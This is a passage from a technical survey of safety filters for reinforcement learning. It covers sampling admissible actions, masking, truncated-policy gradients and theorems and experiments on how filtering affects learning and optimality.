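Both kinds of draw follow the intended distribution exactly. However, they require one safety check per action, which can take too long when an action combines several choices. For example, six motors with ten settings each have a million combinations. At 0.01 milliseconds per check, one decision would take ten seconds, so the filter can test only some of the actions.

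### Rejection sampling

Rejection sampling works for discrete and continuous actions and needs nothing but the safety function:

1. Draw a candidate from a distribution that is easy to sample, such as the uniform distribution over the whole action space.
2. If φ accepts the candidate, return it. Otherwise go back to step 1.

The returned action is uniformly distributed over the admissible set, whatever the set's shape. Suppose a share p of the action space is admissible, and some region inside the admissible set makes up a share q of the action space. Each candidate falls in that region with probability q and is rejected with probability 1 − p. The returned action therefore lies in the region with probability q + (1 − p)q + (1 − p)²q + … = q/p, which is the region's share of the admissible set.

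The number of draws is random. Its mean is 1/p, and the probability that T draws all fail is (1 − p)ᵀ.

| Admissible share | Draws on average | Draws needed to fail at most 1% of the time | Chance that 100 draws all fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 2 | 7 | practically 0 |
| 1/20 | 20 | 90 | 0.6% |
| 1/100 | 100 | 459 | 37% |
| 1/1,024 | 1,024 | 4,714 | 91% |

The last row corresponds to an action space with ten dimensions in which half of each dimension is admissible, since 0.5¹⁰ is 1/1,024. A modest restriction on each motor can therefore make rejection sampling impractical for a machine with many motors.

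Candidates can also be drawn from the policy. The accepted actions then follow the policy's distribution restricted to the admissible set, and p is the probability that a draw from the policy is admissible. For the car 12 m from a wall at 8 m/s, only accelerations from −4 to 0 m/s² are admissible. A normal policy with mean 1 and standard deviation 2 produces one of these about 30 per cent of the time, so the sampler needs about three draws on average. If training moved the mean to 5, the sampler would need about 160. Drawing candidates uniformly between −4 and 4 would still take two draws on average, but the accepted actions would no longer reflect the policy's distribution.

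*Conformal Policy Control* (2026) involves a similar choice of which policy to sample from. It caps a newly trained policy's probability density at β times that of a known safe policy. When the cap seldom applies, sampling from the new policy is more efficient because the sampler accepts almost every candidate.

### Boxes and zonotopes

If each action dimension has its own limits, independent of the others, the admissible set is a box and the sampler never has to reject anything. For a uniform draw it computes

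aᵢ = lᵢ + uᵢ(hᵢ − lᵢ)

in each dimension i, where lᵢ and hᵢ are the limits and uᵢ is a fresh random number between 0 and 1. If the policy treats the dimensions independently, the sampler can follow its preferences just as directly:

aᵢ = F⁻¹( F(lᵢ) + uᵢ(F(hᵢ) − F(lᵢ)) )

F(x) is the probability that the policy's proposal in this dimension is at most x, and F⁻¹ is its inverse. For the car, F(−4) is 0.006 and F(0) is 0.309. With u = 0.5 the bracket equals 0.157, and the sampler returns −1.01 m/s².

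Many admissible sets are not boxes, because the safe range for one motor depends on what the others do. A limit on the combined power of six motors can make the admissible set a six-dimensional ball, and the largest cube that fits inside the ball covers only about 6 per cent of the ball's volume.

A zonotope, with its centre c and generators G, can describe such a set more closely. Drawing the factors β uniformly between −1 and 1 and computing c + Gβ gives uniformly distributed points only if there are as many independent generators as dimensions. With more generators, different factors can lead to the same point, and points near the centre can arise in more ways than points near the edge. In one dimension with two generators of length 1, the action is β₁ + β₂, which ranges from −2 to 2. As with the sum of two dice, middle values are the most common. Only 1 per cent of the draws fall in the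 outermost tenth of the range, half of which lies at each end.

*Zonotope Hit-and-run for Efficient Sampling from Projection DPPs* (Gautier, Bardenet and Valko, 2017) describes how a zonotope in N dimensions splits into non-overlapping tiles, each spanned by N of its generators. The volume of a tile is proportional to |det B|, where B is the matrix of those generators. A sampler can therefore draw exact uniform samples from the zonotope by choosing a tile with probability proportional to |det B| and then drawing uniformly inside it. In two dimensions, the generators (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) produce a hexagon with three tiles of equal area. With 36 generators in six dimensions, there can be 1.9 million tiles, too many to list at every step.

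### Hit-and-run

Hit-and-run sampling is a random walk inside a convex set, meaning a set that contains the straight line between any two of its points. From a known admissible action, it repeats three steps:

1. Choose a random direction, with all directions equally likely.
2. Find where the line through the current point in this direction leaves the set on either side.
3. Move to a random point on the line between these two ends.

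Suppose two motors may each have any non-negative power as long as the sum is at most 1. The walk is at (0.2, 0.3) and the random direction is (0.6, 0.8). After a move of length t, the sum is 0.5 + 1.4t, so t can be at most 0.357. In the opposite direction, the first motor's power reaches zero before the second's, at t = −0.333. The sampler therefore draws t uniformly between −0.333 and 0.357. If t is 0.2, the walk moves to (0.32, 0.46).

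The walk preserves the uniform distribution because moving from x to y is as likely as moving from y to x, since both moves use the same line with the same two ends. To sample from the policy's distribution instead, the sampler draws the new point in step 3 in proportion to the policy's density along the line.

One step leaves the walk close to where it started, so it needs many steps before its position hardly depends on the starting point. *Hit-and-Run Mixes as Fast as the Ball Walk* (Zhang, 2026) proved that the required number grows roughly with the square of the dimension n. The proof assumes that the set has a similar width in all directions and that the walk has a "warm" start, meaning a random starting point whose distribution is already spread over the set. A filter usually starts from a single known action, which the theorem does not cover. Older bounds cover this case but leave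 out a constant factor, so an engineer cannot use them to calculate how many steps to take. *Excluding the Irrelevant* (Stolz, Krasowski and colleagues, 2024) used n³ steps, which is 8 for two action dimensions and 216 for six. If the set is a zonotope, each step requires solving two small optimisation problems, one for each end of the line, so drawing one six-dimensional action requires solving 432.

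If the walk stops too early, the action is still safe because every point of the walk lies inside the admissible set, but it is more likely to be near the starting point than it should be. However, if the set has a hole or a dent, the line between the two ends may pass through inadmissible actions.

Stolz, Eichelbeck and Althoff (2025) combined rejection sampling and hit-and-run in *Improving Stochastic Action-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Truncated Distributions*. Their sampler tries rejection sampling up to 100 times and switches to hit-and-run if every attempt fails. On random sets in two to six dimensions, pure rejection sampling was sometimes extremely slow, and hit-and-run had a much higher median time. The combination removed the extreme cases and had a lower median time in the lower dimensions. For a set made of separate convex pieces, the sampler can choose a piece according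 to the policy's probability of landing in it, then sample within that piece.

### Time limits and second checks

A drone that makes 50 decisions per second has 20 milliseconds for each. If one safety check takes 0.1 milliseconds, the filter can test 200 candidates per decision. If a twentieth of the action space is admissible, all 200 candidates fail in about one of every 28,500 batches. A filter that had to draw a batch at every step would fail this way about every ten minutes. Every sampler therefore needs a time limit and a fallback action already known to be admissible.

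Standard sampling routines do not always include such a fallback. For example, *Generative Policy Improvement from Observational Data* (2026) describes a sampler that tries a fixed number of times to draw an action of a chosen type and, if it fails, returns an ordinary draw of any type. In the drone's filter, such a draw would be inadmissible 95 per cent of the time. A safe fallback keeps the guarantee, but the executed actions no longer follow the intended distribution exactly.

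Box sampling and hit-and-run also depend on a description of the admissible set that may differ from the set φ accepts. A box drawn around a curved set includes inadmissible corners, and a learned set can be wrong anywhere. The filter must therefore apply φ to the finished sample and use the fallback if the sample fails. It can skip this check only if the described set provably lies inside the admissible one, with enough margin for rounding errors.

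A second check is only as reliable as the function that performs it. The filter in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) tests 100 or 200 candidates per step and carries out the passing candidate closest to the original proposal. The test compares a learned estimate of safety with a threshold, so passing it does not prove that an action is safe. If every candidate fails, the robot carries out the average action of a policy trained for safety, without testing that action.

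### Masking with continuous actions

For continuous actions, Krasowski and colleagues proposed a linear formula that maps one box onto another with the same centre. In 2024, Stolz and colleagues extended masking to any convex admissible set with a computable centre and border, and compared three methods.

The ray mask pulls each proposal towards the centre c of the admissible set:

a′ = c + (λ_adm/λ_all)(a − c)

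λ_adm and λ_all are the distances from c, in the direction of a, to the border of the admissible set and of the whole action space. For the car, c is −2. Above −2, the admissible border is 2 away and the border of the action space is 6 away, so the mask divides the distance from c by three. A proposal of 4 becomes 0, and a proposal of 1 becomes −1. Below −2 both borders coincide, so nothing changes. The mask also changes some admissible proposals, for example 0 to −1.33. No two proposals lead to the same action, and the mask does not depend on the network's parameters, so the policy gradient keeps its usual form.

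With the generator mask, the policy chooses the factors β of a zonotope, and the agent executes the action c + Gβ. This needs only a matrix multiplication, but the network must have one output per generator. Exploration is also uneven, for the same reason that drawing the factors uniformly gives uneven samples.

The distributional mask truncates the policy, using the formula for discrete masking with an integral in place of the sum:

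π_m(a|s) = φ(s, a) π(a|s) / Z(s), with Z(s) = ∫ π(a′|s) da′ over the admissible set

Stolz and colleagues sampled from this distribution with hit-and-run, which matches it only approximately because the walk is finite.

They trained agents with PPO on four simulated tasks, using ten random seeds for each method. In the first, called Seeker, an agent moves across a plane to a goal behind an obstacle. In the next two, a quadrotor must hold its position, one in a vertical plane and the other in three dimensions. In the last, a two-legged robot with six motors walks under a limit on combined power. This limit restricts the actions as a safety rule would. The table gives the average return after training.

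| Method | Seeker | Quadrotor, 2D | Quadrotor, 3D | Walker | Training time, Walker (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admissible share | 70% | 28% | 25% | 8% | – |
| PPO alone | −71.0 | −0.80 | −1.00 | 1 | 0.35 |
| Uniform replacement | −60.2 | −0.25 | −0.68 | 235 | 0.88 |
| Ray mask | −20.5 | −0.26 | −0.63 | 1,942 | 0.96 |
| Generator mask | 18.6 | −0.25 | −0.68 | 1,444 | 0.56 |
| Distributional mask | −13.7 | −0.23 | −0.66 | – | about 60 |

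Masking clearly beat uniform replacement on Seeker and the walker but made little difference on the quadrotors. Part of the gap on Seeker comes from the test procedure. During training, the agent with replacement often reached the goal with the help of random actions. In the test, its policy no longer chose actions at random, and it frequently failed to reach the goal.

PPO alone scored almost nothing on the walker because each violation of the power limit ended the run. Without the limit, its return was 2,178, slightly higher than the ray mask's, but only 0.05 per cent of its actions would have stayed within the limit. Returns varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 993 for the ray mask, so the ray mask's lead over the generator mask is uncertain. The distributional mask was about 170 times slower than PPO alone, and Stolz and colleagues did not complete its evaluation on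 the walker.

These results depend on a good description of the admissible set. For the two-dimensional quadrotor, the optimisation that computes the set often found no solution when restricted to boxes, because the safe thrust of one rotor depends on the thrust of the other.

*Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares two versions of the ray mask. One moves only unsafe proposals, while the other moves all proposals smoothly. The smooth version produced better final policies and usually learned faster. In an energy system, the version that moves only unsafe proposals improved faster at first but ended with a worse policy.

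### The gradient of a truncated policy

Truncation changes how the policy should learn. Taking the logarithm of the truncated density and differentiating it with respect to the network's parameters θ gives

∇ log π_m(a|s) = ∇ log π(a|s) − ∇ log Z(s)

for any admissible action a. The last term arises because shifting the policy also changes how much of its probability lies in the admissible set. In 2024, Stolz and colleagues treated Z as a constant and left this term out, because they could not differentiate it for zonotopes.

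Leaving out the second term can reverse an update. For a normal policy with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the first term of the gradient with respect to μ is (a − μ)/σ². The full gradient is (a − m)/σ², where m is the mean of the truncated distribution. In the car example, μ = 1, σ = 2 and m = −1.21. Suppose the car carries out −1 m/s² and the result is better than expected. The incomplete gradient is −0.5, so the update lowers μ. The correct gradient is +0.05 because −1 is above the truncated policy's mean, so μ should rise slightly.

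For a box and a policy that treats each dimension independently, Z is the product of F(hᵢ) − F(lᵢ) over the dimensions, and its gradient is easy to compute. For other convex sets, the 2025 paper by Stolz and colleagues approximates Z by its value for the largest box found inside the set, its value for the smallest box around the set, or a weighted average of the two. The true value always lies between the values for the two boxes.

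Stolz and colleagues tested this with PPO and SAC on extended versions of the Seeker task and on the two-dimensional quadrotor, with ten runs per algorithm. On Seeker, both algorithms struggled or failed to learn with the uncorrected gradient and did best with the outer box. On the quadrotor, exact values for box-shaped sets worked well, but PPO with more general sets did slightly better without the correction. The weighted average had given the most accurate values of Z in separate tests, yet the outer box often led to better policies. They suspect that very small values of Z cause numerical problems, which the outer box reduces by overestimating Z.

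SAC also requires the derivative of a sampled action with respect to the network's parameters. The paper writes the action as a = μ + Lε, where L contains the standard deviations and correlations and ε is random noise truncated to a shifted copy of the admissible set. Holding ε fixed ignores that this copy moves when μ changes. For the car, a small increase in μ raises the median of the truncated policy by only 0.23 times that increase, but with ε fixed, the formula moves the action by the full increase. Differentiating the direct formula for boxes avoids this error.

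### Training a policy whose proposals pass

Rejection sampling needs fewer draws if the policy learns to propose admissible actions. *Efficient Action-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Acceptance-Rejection Method and Augmented MDPs* (Hung, Sun and Hsieh, 2025) introduces ARAM, a method that trains the policy to do this. ARAM draws from the unrestricted policy until a proposal is admissible. It also records each rejected proposal as an imaginary step in which the state stays the same and the agent receives a penalty instead of a reward. The policy therefore learns to avoid such proposals without the machine ever carrying them out.

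Hung and colleagues prove that the best admissible policy for the original task is still optimal in this extended task. They assume that rewards have been rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. This assumption matters because if every real step gave a reward of −1 and a rejected proposal gave only −0.1, the agent would do best in the extended task by proposing inadmissible actions forever. Choosing the weight of the penalty is difficult, so ARAM trains a single policy for many weights and lets the user choose the weight afterwards.

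ARAM was tested on simulated walking and reaching robots, network routing, and bike sharing, with five random seeds. It learned quickly and usually needed between 100 and 100,000 times fewer projections than the other methods. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, a million decisions took 57 seconds, compared with 180 to 254 seconds for the others. ARAM still relied on projection during testing to correct proposals that failed, because a trained policy can have a low acceptance rate in some states.

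### Networks that generate admissible actions

Another approach is to train a network to turn random noise directly into admissible actions. *FlowPG* (2024) uses a normalizing flow, a network that can run in both directions, so each noise value corresponds to exactly one action. The flow learns from examples of admissible actions before reinforcement learning begins. The policy then chooses the noise value, and the flow converts it into an action. The training examples must be spread evenly over the admissible set, so sampling is still necessary, but it happens before reinforcement learning, when there is more time for it.

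*Leveraging Constraint Violation Signals For Action-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains the flow towards a uniform distribution over the feasible actions, so it needs no set of examples, and combines the flow with SAC. For very large discrete action sets, *Generative Modelling of Stochastic Actions with Arbitrary Constraints in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses a flow that produces one number per option and selects the option with the highest number.

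A flow's construction does not prevent it from producing inadmissible actions. Hung and colleagues drew 100 actions at every test step and measured what share was valid before any correction. SPre+, the projection method in their comparison, is a version of SAC that projects and penalises invalid actions.

| Task | SPre+ | FlowPG | ARAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, a one-legged robot | 40% | 98% | 99% |
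| Hopper with a different constraint | 60% | 71% | 80% |
| HalfCheetah | 78% | 78% | 78% |
| Ant, a four-legged robot | 29% | 83% | 100% |
| Network routing | 4% | 98% | 94% |
| Bike sharing, five zones | 31% | 68% | 77% |

Even the better methods failed on a fifth or more of their draws in some tasks. NFWPO, which solves several optimisation problems for each training update, had a higher share of valid draws than ARAM in four of the eight tasks tested, but it takes much longer to train.

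Recent work applies the same idea to large robot policies trained on demonstrations. These policies often use flow matching, which turns noise into a short sequence of movements through many small changes. *ActSafeGuard* (2026) describes the permitted movements as a set with flat sides that depend on what the robot currently observes, and takes the constraints into account during training. Bhattacharya, Kroemer and Tulsiani (2026), in *CS-Pi*, leave the trained policy unchanged and combine rejection with projection:

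1. Draw a movement sequence from the policy.
2. Find the nearest permitted sequence and measure its distance δ from the draw. If δ is below a small tolerance, return the draw.
3. Otherwise, mix the permitted sequence with fresh noise in the proportion n to 1 − n, where n = k/(k + δ). Let the policy turn this mixture into a new sequence, and go back to step 2.

With k = 50, the mixture contains 9 per cent noise at a distance of 5 and 50 per cent at a distance of 50. A draw that was nearly permitted therefore changes only a little, while one that was far off changes enough for the policy to choose a different route, such as passing an obstacle on the other side. If no draw is permitted within a set number of rounds, the sampler can project the last one.

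In a simulated task, a robot arm had to take a cube from a shelf and put it on a table without touching obstacles that were absent from its training data. CS-Pi succeeded in 81 per cent of 150 attempts. Projection alone succeeded in 55 per cent, and often failed because it steered the arm away from the cube as well as the obstacles. Rejection sampling with up to 100 redraws succeeded in 35 per cent and ran the network about 32 times as often as CS-Pi. On a real arm, CS-Pi succeeded in 11 of 20 attempts and projection in 8, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

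CS-Pi offers no hard guarantee, and the arm still hit an obstacle in 3 per cent of the simulated attempts. Bhattacharya and colleagues do not prove that the loop ever reaches a permitted sequence. The tolerance in step 2 also allows draws slightly outside the permitted set, unless the engineer shrinks the set by the same amount. For the real arm, a camera estimated the obstacles' positions only once, at the start, so an error in that estimate would put the permitted set in the wrong place. A permitted sequence may also end in a position from which no movement is safe, because the test covers only the current sequence.

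## What replacement does to the learning problem

An agent that trains with a filter learns from actions it may not have chosen. If it proposes full acceleration and the filter brakes instead, the next state and reward result from braking. The filter is effectively part of the agent's environment, so training can at best find the best policy for this altered environment. Whether that policy is also the best safe policy for the original task depends mainly on how many safe actions the filter rejects.

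### The changed decision problem

In an appendix to their survey, Krasowski and colleagues describe the altered environment for any replacement rule that depends only on the state. Let π_r(ã|s) be the probability that the filter picks the admissible action ã in state s. For a uniform draw from finitely many actions it is 1/|A_φ(s)|, and for a fallback it is 1 for a single action. The transition and reward functions become

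T_φ(s, a, s′) = T(s, a, s′) if φ(s, a) = 1, and otherwise Σ π_r(ã|s) T(s, ã, s′)

r_φ(s, a) = r(s, a) if φ(s, a) = 1, and otherwise Σ π_r(ã|s) r(s, ã)

The sums are over the admissible actions and become integrals when actions are continuous. Admissible actions keep their original consequences. Every inadmissible action has the average consequences of its possible substitutes, so all inadmissible actions in a state become equivalent. Projection is an exception because the substitute also depends on the proposed action, so each inadmissible action has the consequences of the nearest admissible action.

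Suppose a warehouse robot can drive down an aisle fast, at normal speed or slowly. These actions earn rewards of 1, 0.6 and 0.2 and bring it to the next aisle within one step with probability 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. It could also take a shortcut under a crane, which would earn 3 and always reach the next aisle, but the filter rejects this. The filter changes what the agent experiences when it proposes the shortcut:

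| Replacement rule | Average reward | Chance of reaching the next aisle |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 3 | 100% |
| Uniform draw | 0.6 | 50% |
| Driving slowly as fallback | 0.2 | 10% |
| Projection, if driving fast is nearest | 1 | 90% |

The agent can no longer receive the reward of 3, so that reward no longer affects what it learns. Under the first two replacement rules, the agent does better by proposing to drive fast than by proposing the shortcut, while under projection the two proposals are equally good.

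### Why standard algorithms still work

Neither formula depends on time or the agent's policy, so if the filter stays fixed, the altered environment is a Markov decision process whose rules never change. An algorithm proven to converge on all such processes also converges with the filter in place, without modification.

Alshiekh and colleagues make the same argument for their filters and add two conditions. When the filter picks a substitute itself, it must draw from a fixed probability distribution. The agent must also observe the filter's internal state. In their water tank, for example, each valve setting has to last at least three seconds. An agent that sees only the water level cannot predict whether a proposal to close the valve will take effect, because the valve closes if it opened four seconds ago but stays open if it opened one second ago. The environment is then no longer a Markov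 decision process in the quantities the agent observes. Adding the time since the last switch to the agent's input solves this. The agent needs no extra input for simpler rules, where the current state already determines which actions are admissible.

A predictive filter that falls back on a stored plan has the same problem, because the substitute action depends on a plan that the agent may not observe. The argument also fails if the filter keeps updating its model during training, since the same proposed action can then have different consequences at different times. The agent can still converge if the filter eventually stops changing, but until then the problem it is learning to solve keeps changing.

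### The best policy behind a random filter

Convergence alone would be of little use if the altered problem had a poor solution. Hunt and colleagues prove that it does not, for discrete actions and uniform random replacement. Their proof compares policies in the original environment with policies in the filtered one, in two steps:

1. A policy that only proposes safe actions behaves identically in both environments, because the filter never intervenes. It earns the same expected reward in both.
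2. Every policy in the filtered environment has a safe counterpart in the original one. The counterpart takes the probability that the policy gives to unsafe actions and spreads it evenly over the safe ones.

If the warehouse robot's policy proposes the shortcut with probability 0.6 and driving fast with probability 0.4, its counterpart drives fast with probability 0.6 and at each of the other two speeds with probability 0.2. In the filtered environment, the policy earns 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.76 on average. The counterpart earns 0.6 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.2, which is also 0.76. Their probabilities of reaching the next aisle also match.

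Therefore, no policy in the filtered environment can earn more than the best safe policy, which is available there. Hunt and colleagues conclude that an algorithm that converges to the best policy in the original environment will converge to the best safe policy with the filter. Strictly, the algorithm must converge in the filtered environment, which is a different decision process, but any algorithm whose convergence proof covers all such processes meets this condition. In the theorem, "safe" means accepted by the safety check, so a better policy could exist that is in fact safe but that the check rejects.

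Hunt and colleagues prefer random substitutes to fixed ones. They argue that a fixed substitute makes an unsafe proposal indistinguishable from a safe one, so the agent has no reason to avoid it, while a random substitute makes the outcome more variable, which the agent will probably learn to avoid. But most algorithms maximise expected return regardless of variability. A stronger reason is that a uniform draw from the safe actions is worth less on average than the best safe action, unless all safe actions are equally good. A fixed substitute can also discourage unsafe proposals if it is a poor action, as driving slowly is for the robot.

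### A filter that rejects only what it must

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) assumes an ideal filter, which accepts exactly the actions that are truly safe. It starts from a task in which the agent must maximise its return while keeping the probability of ever entering a failure state at exactly zero. Let Ω* be the largest control invariant set that contains only safe states. From any state outside Ω*, every policy has some chance of failing eventually. An action is safe if all its possible next states lie in Ω*.

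Let e(s, a) be the action that the filter carries out when the agent proposes a in state s. Oh and colleagues call a filter perfect if it meets two conditions in every state of Ω*:

- e(s, a) is safe for every proposal a.
- e(s, a) = a whenever a is safe.

The theorem also assumes that every training run starts in Ω*, that the rewards are bounded, and that the transition probabilities, rewards and filter do not change over time. Ω* must also contain at least one state, but it may be empty if the noise is Gaussian.

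Under these assumptions, Oh and colleagues prove that the system stays in Ω* throughout training, whatever the learning algorithm does. They also prove that an algorithm that converges on ordinary decision processes converges on the filtered one. Finally, they prove that if a policy's value in the filtered environment is within ε of the best possible, then the policy, run through the same filter in the original task, is safe and within ε of the best safe policy.

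The first claim follows by induction over steps. As the longer 2025 version of the paper notes, the second carries over only if the algorithm's own requirements still hold, such as suitable step sizes and enough exploration. The second claim applies, for example, to Q-learning with a table of values. Learning with large neural networks usually has no convergence proof, and adding the filter does not provide one.

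The third claim rests on a short calculation. The best achievable value V* satisfies an equation that compares all available actions by their reward plus the discounted value of what follows. For the filtered environment, the right side of this equation is

maxₐ { r(s, e(s, a)) + γ E[V(s′)] }

where the maximum runs over all proposals and s′ is the state that follows e(s, a). By the first condition, the filter only ever carries out safe actions. By the second, it can carry out every safe action, because the agent only has to propose it. The maximum over all proposals therefore equals the maximum over all safe actions, which is the right side of the equation for the original task. Since the discount factor is below 1, the equation has exactly one solution, so the best values agree in every state of Ω*. Put simply, the agent can still choose the best safe action, and no substitute is worth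 more than that.

The definition makes e a deterministic map, which covers projection and a fixed fallback but not a random draw, where the same proposal can lead to different actions. The argument extends to random draws if the rule for drawing is fixed. The value of an unsafe proposal is then an average of the values of safe actions, which cannot exceed the best of them. Adding such proposals leaves the maximum unchanged, so the best values still agree. Hunt and colleagues use the same fact for discrete actions and uniform draws, but they do not relate their safety check to the largest safe set.

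### Two driving tasks

Oh and colleagues tested the theory in Safety Gymnasium, a successor to Safety Gym, with a simulated two-wheel-drive car. In the Goal task, the car had to reach a fixed point without hitting any of four pillars or crossing a square wall. In the Circle task, it had to drive along a circle as fast as possible without crossing the wall. Its sensors supplied 72 numbers per step in the Goal task and 40 in the Circle task, too many to compute the largest safe set on a grid.

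They therefore used reinforcement learning to train a fallback policy and an estimate of the safety value V(s), and built two filters from them. The value filter accepts the agent's action if the estimate is high enough. The rollout filter simulates the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback policy, and accepts the action if the car safely slows almost to a standstill. The rollout filter keeps its guarantee even if the fallback policy is poor, because it accepts only actions that lead to a safe near-stop in simulation. A real car would need a conformant model for this simulation.

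The agents learned with SAC. The comparison included SAC without a filter, where a violation ended the run, and constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which limits the expected number of violations. Each method had five training runs of 100,000 steps on Goal and 150,000 on Circle.

With the rollout filter, the car committed no violations in any run. The value filter allowed some because its estimate was imperfect, but fewer than either unfiltered method. CPO had the most violations on Goal, and plain SAC had the most on Circle. On Goal, the filtered agents ended with about the same return as plain SAC, while CPO was far behind and caught up only with much longer training. On Circle, the agent with the rollout filter learned fastest and finished with a clearly higher return than all the others, including CPO after longer training.

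These results show that a filter need not lower the return, but they are a loose test of the theorem because neither filter was perfect and the best safe return in these tasks is unknown. Two perfect filters should lead to the same final return, but on Circle the returns levelled off at different values for the two filters. The violation counts also exclude the filters' own training, which took 2 million simulated steps, 20 times as many as the agent had on Goal. Oh and colleagues point out that one filter can serve any number of tasks if the dynamics and the failure states stay the same, so this training would not have to be repeated for each task.

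### What an over-cautious filter costs

Oh and colleagues describe the separation between safety and performance as complete. Their claim compares the policy that training approaches in the limit with the best safe policy, which may earn less reward than an unsafe one. The claim holds only if the filter accepts every safe action, and most filters with a hard guarantee reject some safe actions.

The same proof then applies to a smaller set of actions. The agent approaches the best policy the filter accepts, and further training cannot recover the policies it rejects. Suppose the best safe action earns 1 at every step and the discount factor is 0.9. Its value is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. If an over-cautious filter rejects this action and the best remaining one earns 0.8 at every step, the value is 0.8/(1 − 0.9) = 8. The agent loses a fifth of its return even if it learns the best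 policy the filter allows.

The loss can be much larger if the rejected action leads somewhere valuable. Suppose a robot earns 0.1 per step where it is, but could earn 1 per step in a room three steps away, with no reward on the way. With a discount factor of 0.9, going to the room is worth 0.9³ × 10, or about 7.3. If the filter blocks the doorway, the best the robot can do is stay, which is worth 1. The filter rejects only one action in one state, and may rarely intervene once the robot has learned to avoid the door.

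In the example of the car and the wall, the simpler safe set makes the car take about three times as long as the exact one, though both are equally safe. Suppose the car is 12 m from the wall, travels at 6 m/s, can accelerate or brake at 4 m/s² and may not exceed 8 m/s. It has to get within half a metre of the wall as quickly as possible. Suppose also that the filter checks continuously and that there are no disturbances. With the exact safe set, d ≥ v²/8, the car speeds up to 8 m/s, then brakes fully, and arrives after about 2.1 seconds. With the simpler set, d ≥ 2v, its speed in m/s may never exceed half the remaining distance in metres, so it has to slow down from the start and takes 2 × ln(12/0.5), or about 6.4 seconds.

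Engineers can seldom avoid this problem by building a perfect filter. Oh and colleagues put the limit for computing the largest safe set on a grid at about six continuous state variables. Beyond that, engineers usually have to choose between a smaller set that is proven safe and a learned, unproven estimate of the largest one. Oh and colleagues recommend the most permissive filter available, which is sensible for performance, but the filter must still never accept a dangerous action.

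A similar difficulty arises when the safety rule allows some risk. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) extends the state with the amount of risk the agent may still take, because the best policy under a risk limit may depend on what has happened so far. The agent divides this remaining risk among the possible next states. The filter also needs an upper estimate of the lowest risk achievable from each state, and a tighter estimate lets the agent come closer to the best policy within the limit. If the limit is 5 per cent and the unavoidable risk is 2 per cent, a filter that estimates the unavoidable risk at 3 per cent leaves the agent 2 percentage points of risk to use in pursuing reward, instead of 3.

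### Lost exploration

The filter also keeps the agent from learning that a rejected action would have been harmless, because the agent never sees the result. In the doorway example, the agent never enters the room, so it collects no data that would lead an engineer to question the filter.

*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a filter that updates its estimates of the transition probabilities as new data arrive. To improve these estimates, the agent sometimes has to explore actions that the filter does not yet allow, which gives up some safety for information. A hard guarantee rules this out during training, so the data have to come from elsewhere, such as a simulator, or from allowed actions that happen to reduce uncertainty about the model.

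An agent may not find the best policy in the time available, even if the filter blocks no useful action. Alshiekh and colleagues used an exact model of their 15-by-9 grid, yet the filtered agents that proposed one action at a time settled on a path longer than necessary. The only agent to find the best path submitted a ranking of three actions and received no penalty for corrections. Ranking let it learn more from each step by updating its estimates for several actions at once.

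### Why filtered agents often learn faster

In many experiments, though, the filter speeds up learning. *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation* (2024) gives the usual explanation, that the agent has fewer options to explore. This is true of masking, which removes actions from the policy. With replacement, the agent can still propose any action, but Hunt and colleagues point out that some states become unreachable because only unsafe actions lead to them. The agent doesn't need to learn how to act in those states. Runs also no longer end early in a crash, so each one gives the agent more experience of the task.

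The benefit depends on how often an untrained agent would act unsafely. On Circle, where high speed earns reward but also brings the car close to the wall, the rollout filter made learning much faster. Oh and colleagues found a smaller effect on Goal, where the shortest path often avoids the obstacles. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* reports a more extreme case, in which an agent has to reach a goal while an adversary tries to catch it. The filtered agent soon learned to reach the goal, but the unfiltered one never learned to evade the adversary, and its reward stayed low throughout training.

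In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) trained a simulated quadrotor to fly a figure of eight, using PPO and a predictive filter that projects unsafe actions. Agents that trained with the filter and always started from states it had verified reached 80 per cent of their final return in a tenth of the steps that ordinary training needed. They passed a return of 200, out of a possible 250, in 2.5 times fewer steps. Part of this gain came from the verified starting states, which also sped up learning on their own.

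Each training step took about five times as long with the filter, because the filter had to solve an optimisation problem. In computing time, the filtered agent therefore reached 80 per cent of its final return about twice as fast as the unfiltered agent, but took about twice as long to reach a return of 200. On a real drone, where each step takes a fixed amount of flying time, the number of steps matters more than computing time. The extra computation also mattered less in a more detailed simulator, where training without the filter was only about 13 per cent faster per step.

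### Policies that keep triggering the filter

Under the theorems, the best policy in the filtered environment can propose unsafe actions forever. If a car 12 m from a wall at 8 m/s should coast, and the filter projects every positive acceleration to 0, then proposing 0 and proposing 4 m/s² are equally good because the car coasts either way. If the filter instead replaces unsafe actions with a uniform draw from the admissible ones, the best policy can propose an unsafe action only where all admissible actions are equally good, for instance where only full braking remains. A policy that is still learning, however, may trigger the filter often under any replacement rule.

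A policy that has learned to rely on the filter can fail without it. In experiments by Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues, a quadrotor trained with only a weak penalty for corrections earned an average return of 212.6 with the filter and 11.2 without it. A stronger penalty largely removed this dependence, but all the policies still broke the rules without the filter.

Training without a filter and adding one afterwards causes a different problem. The policy may keep pushing towards a limit while the filter keeps pushing it back, which produces a jerky motion called chattering. The quadrotor trained in the ordinary way, with no penalty for violations, averaged 222.1 without the filter, but violated its constraints. With the filter, it averaged 200.2. An agent trained with the filter, verified starting states and a moderate penalty for corrections averaged 214.1, and its rotor commands changed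 less than half as fast. On a real drone, over five flights, the ordinarily trained agent averaged 263.5 out of a possible 375, and the agent trained with the filter averaged 316.1.

The difference was larger in the game Snake. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that one agent won 96 per cent of its games and another won 54 per cent. Both had the filter in place during the test, so much of the gap probably comes from the first agent having learned to play with it.

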